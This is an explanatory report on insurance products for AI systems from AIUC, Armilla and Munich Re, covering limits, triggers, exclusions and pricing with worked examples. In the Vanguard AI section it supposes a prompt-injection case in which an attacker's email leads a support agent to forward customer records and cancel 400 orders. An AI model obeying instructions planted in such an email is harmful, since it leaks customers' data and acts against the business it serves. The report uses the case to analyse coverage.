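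The difference could matter a great deal to a customer. Suppose a hotel chain uses an ElevenLabs voice agent, and the agent wrongly tells 5,000 callers that they can cancel for free. The chain then owes them $200 each, or $1 million in total.

If only ElevenLabs is insured, the hotel has to pay its guests and then try to recover the money from ElevenLabs. A liability policy would pay only what ElevenLabs legally owes. If the contract capped that at a year's fees, as OpenAI's standard terms do, and the hotel's fees were $60,000 a year, the hotel would get at most $60,000, however high the policy's limit. The insurance would only make it more certain that ElevenLabs could pay that amount.

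To give the hotel more protection, ElevenLabs would have to promise more in the contract and use the insurance to fund that promise. AIUC seems to have intended this. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiles start-ups, gives the example of a vendor whose product is stuck in a trial because the customer's lawyers want an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses. The vendor hands over its AIUC-1 certificate and a policy backed by a carrier. This should reassure the lawyers if the vendor's contract and the policy cover the same losses, but not if the contract has a $60,000 cap.

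Alternatively, the policy could name the hotel as an additional insured, so that the hotel could claim for its own liability to guests. The hotel might then have to share one limit with all of ElevenLabs' other customers. Even a $50 million limit would come to less than $17 for each of the three million agents. That could be enough if failures were rare and unrelated, but a fault in the shared platform could affect many customers in the same week.

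The hotel could also get its own agent certified and buy its own policy. This would give it the clearest right to claim and a limit it didn't have to share, but it would need a separate audit and pay a separate premium.

### Which losses, up to what limit

The policy covers data leakage, unauthorised advice and hallucinations that cause financial loss, according to TBPN Digest. ElevenLabs uses the example of an agent that gives a customer incorrect information. AIUC has described its insurance more broadly. When AIUC launched, VentureBeat listed discriminatory hiring, infringement of intellectual property and incorrect automated decisions among the failures that its policies cover.

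That longer list is a poor guide to the cover ElevenLabs bought. According to TBPN Digest's summary of Kvist's account, each company specifies its top three to five risks and buys cover for those. An agent could therefore pass tests in 14 categories but have cover for only a few of them, and a customer who saw both the certificate and the word "insured" might easily assume that the insurance covered everything tested.

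Even for the losses on the list, coverage would depend on the policy's wording. AIUC described its product at launch as liability coverage, so presumably somebody has to make a claim against the policyholder before the carrier pays. If the hotel refunded its guests out of goodwill before any of them complained, a carrier might say there was no liability to insure. The carrier might also dispute whether the agent hallucinated. An agent that accurately reads out an old cancellation policy because the hotel forgot to update the file has given incorrect information without inventing anything.

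AIUC claimed in July 2025 that its maximum coverage was $50 million per policyholder, Coverager reported. That was about seven months before ElevenLabs announced its policy, and ElevenLabs' limit could be far lower. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, charted the limits that sellers of AI insurance offered in October 2026, with figures for several of AIUC's rivals but none for AIUC.

The reported maximum of $50 million would easily cover most of the failures that AIUC uses as examples, such as a misquoted refund policy. But it would cover only a quarter of the worst case in the company's pitch, in which a $20 coding agent does $200 million of damage (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

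### The carriers behind AIUC

AIUC sells the insurance but does not put up the capital behind it. TBPN Digest says traditional insurers currently hold the risk on their balance sheets. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC has no carrier licence and works as a managing general agent (MGA), like Armilla, keeping a commission on the premium. That commission may also be higher when claims are low. The carrier would have to pay a large claim, but AIUC might lose some of its commission, and the carrier might stop working with it.

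This makes the carrier's identity important to anyone relying on the policy, but neither company has disclosed it. ElevenLabs refers to "leading insurers", and AIUC used a similar phrase at its launch. Parekh, summarising an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article, includes AIUC among the start-ups backed by the Lloyd's market. Mindgard mentions Beazley, an insurer with syndicates at Lloyd's, as a partner of AIUC, but gives no source. The two accounts are consistent, and Lloyd's backing seems likely, but neither links a particular carrier to the ElevenLabs policy.

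### How test results are meant to affect the terms

AIUC said at its launch that it ties both the cost and the availability of insurance directly to audit results, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The link to availability is easier to see, since ElevenLabs says its certificate enabled its cover and Kvist says insurers are offering AI-specific cover to companies that earn one. These statements don't show that the test screens out bad risks. It would help to know how many vendors applied and failed, or whether the same carriers would have insured ElevenLabs without a certificate.

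Kvist compares the pricing to car insurance, where drivers pay less if their cars have airbags and anti-lock brakes. Goldman writes that, in Kvist's view, agents that pass the audit "could get better terms". VentureBeat reports that AIUC bases its prices on thousands of attempts to make a system fail. The certificate is pass or fail, but TBPN Digest reports that the tests also produce a score that affects the policy, so two certified companies could pay different premiums.

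A certificate alone would put all the vendors that pass in the same class, even if their agents' failure rates differed widely. An insurer could use the scores to distinguish between them, provided the scores came from the first round of testing. Before the final audit, vendors fix the faults that AIUC finds, so even a weak agent might then pass nearly every test it had already been given. The first-round scores could better reflect how good each vendor is at finding its own mistakes.

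AIUC does not appear to have published any evidence that its pricing works this way. There is no public premium for a certified agent to compare with the premium for an uncertified one, no formula that turns a score into a price, and no comparison of test scores with later losses. AIUC has also not said publicly how test results affect coverage limits, though it would make sense for a carrier to offer more cover to an agent with better results.

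TBPN Digest reports that Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects the data to price AI risks more precisely. This is common in a new line of insurance, but it means the evidence doesn't yet support the comparison with airbags. Car insurers can compare the claims of drivers who have a safety feature with the claims of those who don't. AIUC's carriers have test results but few, if any, claims to compare them with, so the premium for a given score must depend heavily on judgement.

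### AIUC's founders and funding

Kvist and Rajiv Dattani founded the company in 2024, according to Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*. Goldman also lists Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer, as a co-founder. AIUC is the trading name of Caliber Labs PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose).

Kvist joined Anthropic in 2022 as its first product and go-to-market hire, and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. Dattani was a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, where he led work on insurance, and then chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Wang had founded a consumer underwriting business.

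AIUC announced a $15 million seed round on 23 July 2025. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, led the round through his firm NFDG. The venture capital firms Emergence and Terrain, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, and former security chiefs from Google Cloud and MongoDB also took part. Preqin puts the company's value after the round at $57.43 million, which would mean the new investors bought roughly a quarter of it. Cosmos Ventures is another backer, according to Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, an interview with Kvist.

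On 22 September 2026 Neely, an adviser on technology and AI governance, wrote that AIUC had raised $40 million, citing an interview with Kvist by the publication Latent Space. Neely gives no investors or valuation, and the wording leaves some doubt about whether the $40 million is a single new round or includes the earlier $15 million.

Either way, this money is for building a business, not paying claims. If the $40 million was all new, AIUC has raised $55 million, and one claim at its reported maximum would use up nearly all of it. That is a good reason for a start-up to sell policies on behalf of carriers, whose capital and reputation also let AIUC start selling sooner. Kvist has told Goldman that insurance for AI agents could be a $500 billion market by 2030, larger than cyber insurance. No public information about AIUC's sales comes close to supporting that forecast.

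### Many certificates, one publicised policy

A certificate makes a company a candidate for AIUC's insurance, but the company has to buy the insurance separately. ElevenLabs is the only company publicly known to have both. KPMG and Fieldguide have announced AIUC-1 certification, but neither is publicly known to have bought a policy. Nor are the other certificate holders that KPMG names, such as Harvey, Cursor and Lovable.

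Some reports don't clearly distinguish the standard from the insurance. TBPN Digest says that Intercom, the maker of the Fin agent, has "signed on" along with ElevenLabs, which could refer to the standard, the insurance or both. The ElevenLabs customer with the property agent obtained a certificate, but ElevenLabs doesn't say whether the customer also bought insurance.

Certificates are becoming easier to check. The Cloud Security Alliance now recognises certified organisations in its public STAR Registry, SecurityBrief UK reports. One entry, *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, is for a company that sells AI sales coaching. There seems to be no equivalent register of insured agents. To check whether a vendor is insured, a customer must ask for the policy, or at least a certificate of insurance that gives the carrier, dates and limit.

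More companies may be insured than have said so. Businesses often keep quiet about their liability cover, partly because a claimant who knows the limit may demand the full amount. Others may have decided that a certificate is enough. One of AIUC's early clients, the customer support company Ada, wanted to sell to a large social media company that had doubts about the risks. Kvist told VentureBeat that AIUC ran independent tests and that the results helped persuade the buyer. A vendor in Ada's position might reasonably pay for the tests but not the insurance.

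Neither AIUC nor ElevenLabs appears to have reported a claim or payout under the policy. This is weak evidence of how safe the agents are, because the policy became public only ten months ago, liability claims can take years to settle, and settlements are often confidential. Until a claim becomes public, outsiders can't tell how the carriers interpret the policy's wording or how quickly they pay.

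## Armilla's performance warranties and liability insurance

Armilla evaluated AI models for about three years before it offered to pay out when they failed, first through a performance warranty and then, from 2025, through liability insurance. AIUC instead wrote a standard and arranged insurance for companies that meet it.

### From testing models to selling insurance

Armilla started in Toronto in 2020. Its staff came from the Canadian AI firm Element AI, the consultancy Deloitte, and insurers and brokerages. Armilla says they have completed more than 500 evaluations of AI systems in regulated industries. Karthik Ramakrishnan, the chief executive, had earlier built AI applications for businesses, which complained that the systems made mistakes. In *Insurance for AI?*, Ramakrishnan told Drabik that friends in insurance had pointed out that insurers would have to reconsider how they underwrite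 a company if AI took over more business processes.

In 2023 Armilla joined the Lloyd's Lab, a ten-week programme in which start-ups develop insurance products with advice from people in the Lloyd's market. Armilla designed both the warranty and the liability policy there and secured backing from Lloyd's syndicates, according to Lloyd's (*Armilla AI*).

Armilla (2023) announced its first warranty, Armilla Guaranteed, on 28 September 2023. Its backers were Chaucer, an insurer at Lloyd's, and the reinsurers Swiss Re and Greenlight Re. Four days later, Lin (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Is Your AI Model Going Off the Rails?* that insurers had begun to offer financial protection against failing models.

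Chaucer and Greenlight Re also invested in Armilla as part of a C$4.5 million funding round (Torys, *Armilla AI C$4.5 million seeding funding*, 2024). Armilla became a Lloyd's coverholder in 2024, with Chaucer sponsoring its application. By October 2024, the trade publication The Insurer was calling Armilla's change from measuring risk to selling insurance a "strategic pivot", in an article that Armilla (2024) republished.

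The pivot was incomplete. In Ivey Business School's teaching case *Virtually Guaranteed by Armilla AI* (2025), students consider whether Ramakrishnan should focus on evaluations, which had a record of success, on insurance, or on both. Armilla still does both, so it can evaluate a product and then earn money from insuring it.

### How the warranty works

BUDDI AI, one of the first vendors to use Armilla's warranty, sells software that turns patients' charts into billing codes. It promised hospitals that the software would automatically code over 70% of their charts each month at 95% accuracy, and the warranty backed that promise.

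The most detailed public terms date from June 2024, when One80 Intermediaries, an American wholesale broker, was offering the warranty. They appear in the broker's *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) and *Brokers' Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Armilla's current terms may differ.

Armilla has to evaluate the model's accuracy, robustness and fairness before it issues any warranty. For billing software, accuracy would be the share of charts coded correctly. Robustness is how well that figure holds up on unfamiliar input, such as charts from a hospital that uses different abbreviations. Fairness might mean that the software makes no more mistakes on older patients' charts than on younger patients'. Ramakrishnan considers robustness the most important thing to test, and Armilla tests it by giving a model data unlike anything in its training. In 2023 the company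 said an assessment took a few hours.

The 2024 terms mention training and test data that Armilla evaluated, but they don't specify who supplies it. Presumably the vendor supplies most of it, since only the vendor has the training data. Armilla adds the unusual inputs and also looks for partners that generate test data, according to its *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together*. The source matters to the buyer because a hospital whose charts are messier than the vendor's test charts may never see 95%, even if the evaluation was honest.

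Armilla's *AI Warranties Gain Ground* (2025) gives the examples of a warranty that a model will predict with 92% accuracy on a defined dataset and a warranty that a chatbot will cut escalations to human staff by 20%. The accuracy warranty is much easier to verify, because escalations also depend on what customers ask and how the buyer runs its call centre.

Under the 2024 terms, Armilla gave the warranty to the buyer, whom the term sheet calls the "named insured". Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* now says that the vendor makes the promise in its own contract and the insured warranty pays for the remedy. The buyer's protection could be similar either way, but the buyer's claim is now more clearly against the vendor.

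If the software doesn't perform as warranted, the buyer first notifies the vendor and gives it an agreed period to fix the problem. The buyer can then file a request with Armilla, supplying the relevant dates, the expected results, the data needed to reproduce the failure, and access to the version of the model in use. Many buyers would need the vendor's help to provide that access. For example, a hospital that uses the software over the internet doesn't have a copy of the model. Armilla checks the request and pays the buyer directly.

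### The remedy and its caps

The remedy in 2023 was a refund of the licence fee. The 2024 term sheet was similar, with a limit equal to the model's annual cost and no deductible. The premium was 3% to 5% of the subscription, and the assessment cost another $10,000 to $20,000. Vendors with several customers for the same model did not have to pay for the assessment each time.

Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for its billing software. The premium would be $6,000 to $10,000, and the hospital could recover at most $200,000. A payout schedule, which is not public, would determine how much it received for a given shortfall in the software's performance. If faulty codes from the software led insurers to reject $2 million of the hospital's bills, the warranty would leave at least $1.8 million uncovered.

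Coverage was also capped at $1 million per contract and $3 million per model. If 20 hospitals each paid $200,000 for the same software and a fault entitled them all to full refunds, the refunds would total $4 million, $1 million more than the model's cap.

The warranty excluded some other likely causes of failure, including cyberattacks, adversarial attacks, use outside the agreed purpose, and data that was missing or misleading compared with what Armilla had tested. It also did not apply if the vendor had modified the model in a way that changed its performance. Vendors often update their software, so a hospital could lose its protection because of an update it did not request and might not know about.

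Armilla may have relaxed some of these terms. Its *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* describes a warranty for a bank's AI assistant that supported promises about the assistant's resistance to jailbreaking and to disclosing sensitive data. The warranty would be of little use if it still excluded every adversarial attack.

At least one Armilla warranty goes further than a refund. In November 2025 Armilla (2025) announced a warranty for MKIII, whose model predicts whether borrowers will default on loans from credit unions (lenders that their customers own). The warranty compensates for verified losses if the model's accuracy falls below a threshold that Armilla has verified. A refund would help little here, because a lender could lose far more on bad loans than it paid for the software. MKIII's co-founder said the main value was that lenders could hold less capital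 against the loans, according to Insurance Business' *AI makes mistakes?*. Munich Re also insures the model under aiSure, according to Munich Re's *Case Study*.

It is not always obvious whether such a product is legally a warranty or insurance. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) warned that AI performance guarantees often have features of both, and that insurance laws vary between American states. The 2024 term sheet had a policy period, a premium and a named insured, which makes the product look much like insurance. In June 2026 Armilla was calling it "Warranty and SLA Insurance", after the service-level agreements in which vendors promise a standard of performance.

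### The liability policy of April 2025

Customers of the warranty wanted broader protection against legal claims, and Chaucer (2025) announced a liability policy for them on 22 April 2025. Armilla sells the policy under a binder, an agreement that lets it issue policies on behalf of a group of carriers led by Chaucer. The policy was first available to American companies and covered claims arising anywhere in the world. An Armilla representative told Insurance Journal that the company planned to expand to the United Kingdom and the European Union, but Armilla still sells only through brokers in the United States and Canada.

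The policy covers legal defence and liability when a third party makes a claim over an AI system's underperformance. Chaucer names hallucinations and model drift as examples of underperformance. Drift is a decline in performance over time, often because conditions have changed since the model's training. A loan model might drift when interest rates rise and previously safe borrowers start to miss payments.

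*Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article reprinted by Armilla, reports that the policy at launch paid out only if the insurer judged that the AI had performed worse than initially expected. A claim or a mistake alone was not enough. Armilla's own announcement (Armilla, 2025) described a less strict trigger, which included a failure to perform as intended, or "critical errors, hallucinations or inaccuracies leading to damages". This wording suggests that one serious error might be enough. The Financial Times account is probably the better guide to the original policy because it directly addresses whether a single mistake would trigger it.

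The distinction could have decided whether Armilla's policy would have covered Air Canada's loss. Armilla said it would have if the airline's chatbot had performed worse than expected. But one wrong answer to one passenger doesn't show that it did. If the chatbot had always been wrong about that fare, it might have been performing as well as it did on its first day.

Ordinary E&O insurance can cover a single negligent mistake, but the coverage may be small. A broker at Lockton, which offers Armilla's products, told the Financial Times that a policy with a $5 million limit might cap coverage for AI losses at $25,000.

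### A chatbot that falls from 95% to 85%

Armilla illustrated the liability policy with a chatbot that gives correct information 95% of the time at first but only 85% later. Suppose an airline uses this chatbot to answer 100,000 questions a year. At 95% accuracy it gives 5,000 wrong answers, and at 85% it gives 15,000.

Showing that accuracy has fallen requires a baseline and a later measurement that uses the same definition of a correct answer. Armilla says it assesses the model at the outset. The airline would probably have to collect the later evidence, and the insurer would judge it. The airline could have staff grade a random sample of 200 conversations. If 170 answers were right, it could be fairly confident that the true figure was between 80% and 90%, well below the baseline. A fall to 93% would be harder to establish and might require more than 600 conversations.

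The two sides could still disagree about what to measure. Suppose a winter storm leads thousands of passengers to ask about cancelled flights, a subject the chatbot has always handled badly. The chatbot might still score 95% on the original test questions, which would suggest that the model hasn't changed, but handle only 85% of real conversations correctly. The contract would have to specify which figure counts.

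The next table shows what the airline might recover if it pays $200,000 a year for the chatbot and holds both products. It assumes the 2024 warranty terms, with a threshold between 85% and 95%, and the liability trigger that the Financial Times reported.

| What happens | Warranty | Liability policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls to 85%, and nobody sues | Up to $200,000, if the vendor fails to fix it | Nothing |
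| Accuracy falls to 85%, and a lawsuit costs $900,000 in damages and $300,000 in legal fees | Up to $200,000, if the vendor fails to fix it | Up to $1.2 million, less the deductible |
| Accuracy stays at 95%, and one wrong answer leads to a $1 million lawsuit | Nothing | Probably nothing |

The airline can collect on the warranty without suing the vendor. In *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025), Michael Giuliano of the broker McGill and Partners stressed this advantage over typical E&O cover. Neither product would fully cover the cost of staff correcting 10,000 extra wrong answers, or the bookings the airline lost because of them.

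The last row of the table is the most worrying for a deployer. Even at 95% accuracy, the system gives 5,000 wrong answers a year, which both parties expected from the start. The airline would have to pay for those errors itself or rely on another policy.

Armilla has also not publicly explained whether, after accuracy has fallen, its liability policy covers claims over all wrong answers or only those that the decline caused. About a third of the 15,000 wrong answers would have occurred anyway, and usually nobody could tell which ones. Covering all 15,000 would be simpler, but the same wrong answer would then be insured in December and uninsured in January.

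Armilla's *AI Insurance* (2026) explains that the liability policy backs a vendor's indemnity for harmful outputs in a sales contract, while the warranty backs its guarantee of performance. A vendor that has promised both would need both products.

### Broader cover and the $25 million limit

In January 2026 Armilla (2026) raised its maximum limit to $25 million per organisation and began to describe the policy as "all risks". It now listed six kinds of loss:

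- other people's financial losses from a model's errors
- claims over outputs, such as defamation or the disclosure of trade secrets
- mistakes by AI agents, including wrong decisions and misuse of tools
- leaks of private data without a security breach
- damage to other people's property
- defence costs and insurable fines under AI regulations

In insurance, "all risks" normally means that a policy covers any loss of the relevant kind that it doesn't exclude. The exclusions therefore matter most, but Armilla does not appear to have published them. Its descriptions of the cover also aren't entirely consistent. In June 2026 it said the policy covers discriminatory outputs and copyright infringement, neither of which is on the January list. It also said in January that the policy extends to traditional general liability coverage, which usually includes bodily injury, but the list omits bodily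 injury, though it includes property damage.

Armilla's coverage of healthcare is also uncertain. *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model*, published by the anonymous website AgentInsured, claims that Armilla will not insure medical diagnosis or mental health applications. This is weak evidence, but it could be true even though Armilla includes healthcare among the industries it covers. Armilla might insure billing software, for example, which is much less likely to injure a patient than diagnostic software.

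Armilla may also have loosened the original trigger. Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* still ties most of the cover to "underperformance", but only one of the three example claims in Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* involves a stated measure of performance. In that example, a purchasing agent falls below the order accuracy set in its policy and sends clients' orders to the wrong suppliers. In another, a retailer's chatbot starts quoting a refund policy that doesn't exist, customers bring a class action, and the insurer pays the settlement, but Armilla mentions no accuracy threshold for the chatbot. Perhaps the policy sets one only for some systems, in which case the airline with the $1 million lawsuit might now be covered.

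The $25 million limit also has a second cap of $5 million per model, so a company would need to insure at least five models to reach the full amount. This seriously restricts the vendors that Armilla most wants as customers. Dawson (2026), Armilla's head of distribution, writes in *Covering AI* that large companies increasingly require their AI vendors to carry insurance, often for more than $10 million per claim. A start-up with one product could not meet a $10 million requirement through Armilla's policy alone.

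Legal fees also count towards the limit. In Armilla's chatbot example, the policy pays the settlement and agreed defence costs "within the limit". If a company spent $1 million defending a claim under a policy with a $5 million limit, it would have $4 million left for damages.

A vendor's total cover would also depend on how the policy defines a model. A vendor might sell five agents that all use the same underlying model from another developer. It could have $25 million of cover if the agents count as five models, but would have only $5 million for all five if they count as one.

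### Vanguard AI

Armilla and Chaucer launched Vanguard AI on 10 February 2026. It combines Chaucer's cyber and technology E&O insurance with Armilla's AI liability policy, and is meant to prevent the disputes over which policy should pay that can arise when a company buys these coverages separately.

Chaucer's part pays first for losses from data breaches, ransomware, outages and failures in technology services. Armilla's part covers losses from a model's errors or an agent's actions when no cyber event has occurred. When an incident involves both, the insurers allocate the claim by type of harm, under rules set beforehand (Armilla, 2026). Piers Tuggey, Chaucer's head of cyber, presented this as an alternative to extending cyber policies to a risk not reflected in their prices.

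AI liability has a limit of $25 million or more, and cyber and technology have a separate limit of $10 million. An $8 million settlement over a chatbot's bad advice would therefore not reduce the money available for a ransomware attack later that year. The cap of $5 million per model does not appear in the announcement. If it applies here too, Armilla's part would pay at most $5 million of the settlement.

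Losses from prompt injection would be harder to allocate under these rules. Suppose an attacker's email gets a company's AI support agent to forward customer records and cancel 400 orders. This could be a cyber event because someone attacked the company. It could also be a performance failure, because the attacker did not break into anything and a better agent would have ignored the email. If the rules allocate losses by type of harm, the leaked records might fall under Chaucer's cyber cover and the cancelled orders under Armilla's. That split would be sensible, but it is only a guess because the rules are not public.

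Chaucer is on both sides of the arrangement because it also leads the carriers behind Armilla's policy. This should reduce its incentive to shift a claim from one side to the other, but some incentive remains because AXIS Capital and Convex also back Armilla's policy and would presumably pay part of any claim made under it.

### Whether Armilla tests every applicant

Companies that want a warranty have to let Armilla evaluate their product. It is less clear that Armilla tests every system it covers under the liability policy.

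Some of Armilla's statements suggest that it assesses each AI system before insuring it. In January 2026 it said each policy includes independent certification of the AI system. It also says its underwriters set prices using a "technical review of each system" and data on past AI incidents and lawsuits. Armilla's *Assess Risk With the AI Experts* describes red-teaming and tests of accuracy and fairness, the results of which are used directly in its insurance.

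Other statements suggest that paperwork or someone else's tests may be enough. Dawson writes that Armilla reviews "the controls and assessments carried out by AI developers and deployers". Its underwriting also draws on customers' data and partner companies' evaluations and audits. In June 2026 it told start-ups they could have cover within 24 hours. That would leave little time for a thorough evaluation, although the 24 hours may start only once an applicant has submitted everything, and Armilla once said its own assessments took a few hours.

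Armilla most likely reviews technical information about every applicant's system but runs its own tests on only some of them. Armilla's *AI Errors Just Cost You $1M. Are You Covered?* (2025) advises brokers to ask which AI tools have become critical to a client, what kinds of models those tools use, whether anyone has tested them under realistic conditions, and what damage a failure could do. An underwriter could learn a good deal from the answers to such questions, but less than from a test, particularly if the applicant had never measured how often its chatbot was wrong.

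Armilla can also estimate a new applicant's risk from its past evaluations of similar systems. Ramakrishnan told Thaler (2025), in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, that this data shows how likely a model is to fail in a given field and what losses might follow, even without years of insurance claims. The claim about failure rates is plausible, but the claim about losses is harder to accept because tests don't measure what a failure costs. Five hundred evaluations is also a small number when divided among lending, hiring, customer service and other uses, and some of them probably predate today's AI agents.

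A test before the sale cannot detect drift, which happens later, so someone has to measure the system again during the policy year. Armilla counts monitoring among the information it can use, but it has not said publicly that every policyholder must do it. A company that stops measuring its chatbot's accuracy after launch may find it hard to prove that it fell from 95% to 85%, even if thousands of customers noticed.

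## Munich Re's aiSure and insurance against missed error rates

Munich Re has insured the accuracy of AI models since 2018, two years before Armilla opened. Its aiSure policies typically pay when a model's error rate exceeds an agreed limit, whether or not anybody sues. Munich Re therefore needs a good estimate of how often the model will be wrong, and its researchers have published some of the statistical methods for making one.

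### From an anti-fraud model to Mosaic

Munich Re's first AI policy covered a model that detects fraud, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, reports that aiSure had few buyers at first and that Munich Re formed a dedicated AI team only in 2021, after business had picked up. The company insured its first large language model in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT appeared, according to its February 2024 white paper *Insuring Generative AI*.

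Other firms help to sell aiSure. The broker Superscript (2023) was offering it by May 2023, and iTOO now offers it in South Africa. The largest publicised arrangement began on 27 February 2026, when the specialist insurer Mosaic launched a version for AI developers and vendors. Mosaic underwrites and markets the policies through its cyber specialists, while Munich Re contributes analytics and experience (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Michael von Gablenz, who heads Munich Re's AI insurance team, said the partnership brings aiSure's expertise "to the reinsurance side", so Munich Re presumably reinsures the policies Mosaic sells.

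The partners offer up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars in "initial capacity", according to Insurance Edge's *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover* (2026). Capacity usually means the most an insurer will commit to one risk, so €15 million is probably the highest limit a single vendor can buy. Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment still fall under the vendor's cyber and technology E&O policies.

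In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, says this type of cover already has claims experience. Neither company appears to have published the number of claims or the amounts paid, so outsiders can't use that experience to judge the pricing.

### A vendor's promise and a company's own losses

A vendor buys aiSure to fund a promise to its customers, much as it might buy Armilla's warranty. For example, the vendor might guarantee that its software will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. If the software catches fewer, Munich Re compensates the customer for the resulting losses. That compensation could be far larger than the licence-fee refund under Armilla's 2024 warranty.

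Some of these promises cover single errors rather than an error rate. Barkr, a client of Munich Re's *aiSure*, values luxury goods that borrowers offer as collateral and pays the difference if a valuation is wrong. If Barkr valued a watch at €50,000 and the lender could sell it for only €38,000, the lender might receive €12,000. Munich Re would then reimburse Barkr.

A company can also insure against losses from its own use of AI, including models it built. For example, a carmaker might use AI for the final inspection of its cars and insure against the error rate rising above a threshold.

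Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* gives the example of a large regional bank that used to have property valuers check homes before it granted mortgages. Professional indemnity insurance protected the bank against overvaluations. The bank wanted to use its own AI models instead, but worried that they would overvalue homes. Munich Re reviewed the model and agreed to cover the bank's losses if the AI made a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. Munich Re gives no figures and does not name the bank, so the case may be composite or hypothetical.

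Suppose the model values a €300,000 house at €400,000 and the bank lends 80% of that, €320,000. If the borrower defaults at once and the house sells for €300,000, the bank loses €20,000 plus its costs. With a correct valuation, it would have lent only €240,000 and lost nothing. But most borrowers do not default, so most overvaluations would cost the bank nothing. The bank was also concerned with the value on the date of signing, so a later fall in house prices would presumably not count.

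The comparison with a human valuer makes intuitive sense but would be hard to apply, because the bank no longer has a human value each house. One solution would be to measure how often valuers made serious mistakes in the past and insure only the model's errors above that rate. Another would be to have several valuers review each disputed case, though they would already know that something had gone wrong.

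Munich Re describes its cover as suited to frequent, small losses that add up. It also sells cover for lawsuits over discrimination or copyright, which works more like ordinary liability insurance. Its subsidiary HSB launched a separate AI liability policy for small businesses in March 2026 (Musselwhite, 2026, *Munich Re’s HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses*).

### How the underwriters review a model

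The insurer and the policyholder first have to agree on what counts as an error. Bertram gave The Royal Gazette three examples of guarantees: a valuation within 10% of the final sale price, 95% of defects detected, and 98% of fraudulent transactions identified. Mosaic sets the threshold separately for each risk. A fraud model could catch 98% of fraud by flagging nearly every transaction, so a sensible guarantee would also limit false alarms.

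A contract that uses a threshold such as "within 10%" has to specify whether that means 10% of the model's prediction or 10% of the sale price. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Munich Re and the University of Oxford, uses the prediction, whereas Bertram's example uses the sale price. If a model values a house at €442,000 and the house sells for €400,000, the error is 9.5% of the prediction but 10.5% of the sale price.

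Munich Re then reviews how the developer built the model. *Insuring AI*, a set of slides by Prosiegel, one of the company's underwriters, lists four areas: the business problem, data preparation, training, and plans for monitoring and updating. For example, a reviewer might discover that a bank's valuation model was trained only on city flats, although the bank also lends on farmhouses. Testing the model on more city flats would not reveal this.

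Prosiegel's list of performance data includes stress tests, variation over time, variation between subsets of the data, and the outlook for the business. A model that makes errors in 1.5% of cases every month is a better risk than one whose error rate swings between 0.5% and 2.5%, even though the average is the same. Mosaic also requires past predictions that it can compare with actual outcomes, which could exclude a new product with no track record.

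Singh and colleagues use such data to estimate a failure rate. They take past cases that the model did not see in training, measure the error in each prediction, and calculate how often it exceeds the tolerance. In the simplest case, this is close to plain counting. They prove that their method, which they call inverse conformal prediction, gives an estimate that is on average no lower than the true failure rate, whatever the distribution of the errors. For a variant that makes fuller use of scarce data, they prove only that the true rate is at most twice the average estimate, although the variant did better than this guarantee in simulations.

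The qualification "on average" matters because an insurer with hundreds of unrelated policies can tolerate some estimates that are too low if others are too high. An insurer with only five has less room for error.

Models that sort cases into categories attach a confidence score to each answer. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) reports that these scores are often too high, so an insurer that relied on them would charge too little. The paper compares the raw scores with several corrections on five sets of images, and no method was best in every test. A correction called isotonic regression was often accurate but tended to understate the risk. The paper's own version of inverse conformal prediction was generally cautious, sometimes excessively.

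Finally, the insurer sets a premium, which Munich Re says depends on how robust the model is. It does not appear to have published a formula. Insurance Business reports that von Gablenz has said the company will insure a broad range of error rates and reflect them in the premium, so a high error rate need not rule out cover. In the case of MKIII, the loan-screening company that Armilla and Munich Re both back, lenders collectively paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions of dollars of cover. That suggests a premium of about a tenth of the limit, though the figures are too vague for a more precise estimate.

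### An illustrative policy

The figures in this example are invented. A vendor sells mortgage lenders software that reads applicants' incomes from their payslips. In a test, the software misreads 30 of 2,000 payslips, an error rate of 1.5%.

The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than the estimated 1.5%, because another 2,000 payslips would produce a different number of errors. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is the square root of 0.015 × 0.985 / 2,000, or about 0.27 percentage points. A policy threshold of 2% would be half a percentage point above the estimate, or about 1.8 standard errors. About 3% of the area under a bell curve lies further out than that, so the chance that the true rate exceeds 2% is about 3%.

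This common approximation is slightly too optimistic because, with only 30 errors, the uncertainty extends further above the estimate than below it. An exact calculation that assumes no prior knowledge of the error rate gives a chance of about 6%.

Suppose lenders then process 10,000 payslips, and the software misreads 350, which is 150 more than the threshold of 200. If the policy pays €400 for each error above the threshold, it pays €60,000. A fixed sum per error avoids arguments over what each one cost, and the Geneva Association reports that some insurers pay preset amounts for defined AI failures. If each error actually costs €400, the lenders or the vendor still bear €80,000 for the first 200.

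The threshold has a large effect on the price. If the policy covered every error, the insurer would expect to pay for about 150, or €60,000, in an ordinary year. With a threshold of 1.5%, it would expect to pay roughly €5,000, because the count would exceed 150 about half the time, but usually not by much. At 2%, the expected payout falls to a few hundred euros. Prosiegel describes the business as insuring "errors above expectation", which fits the higher thresholds best.

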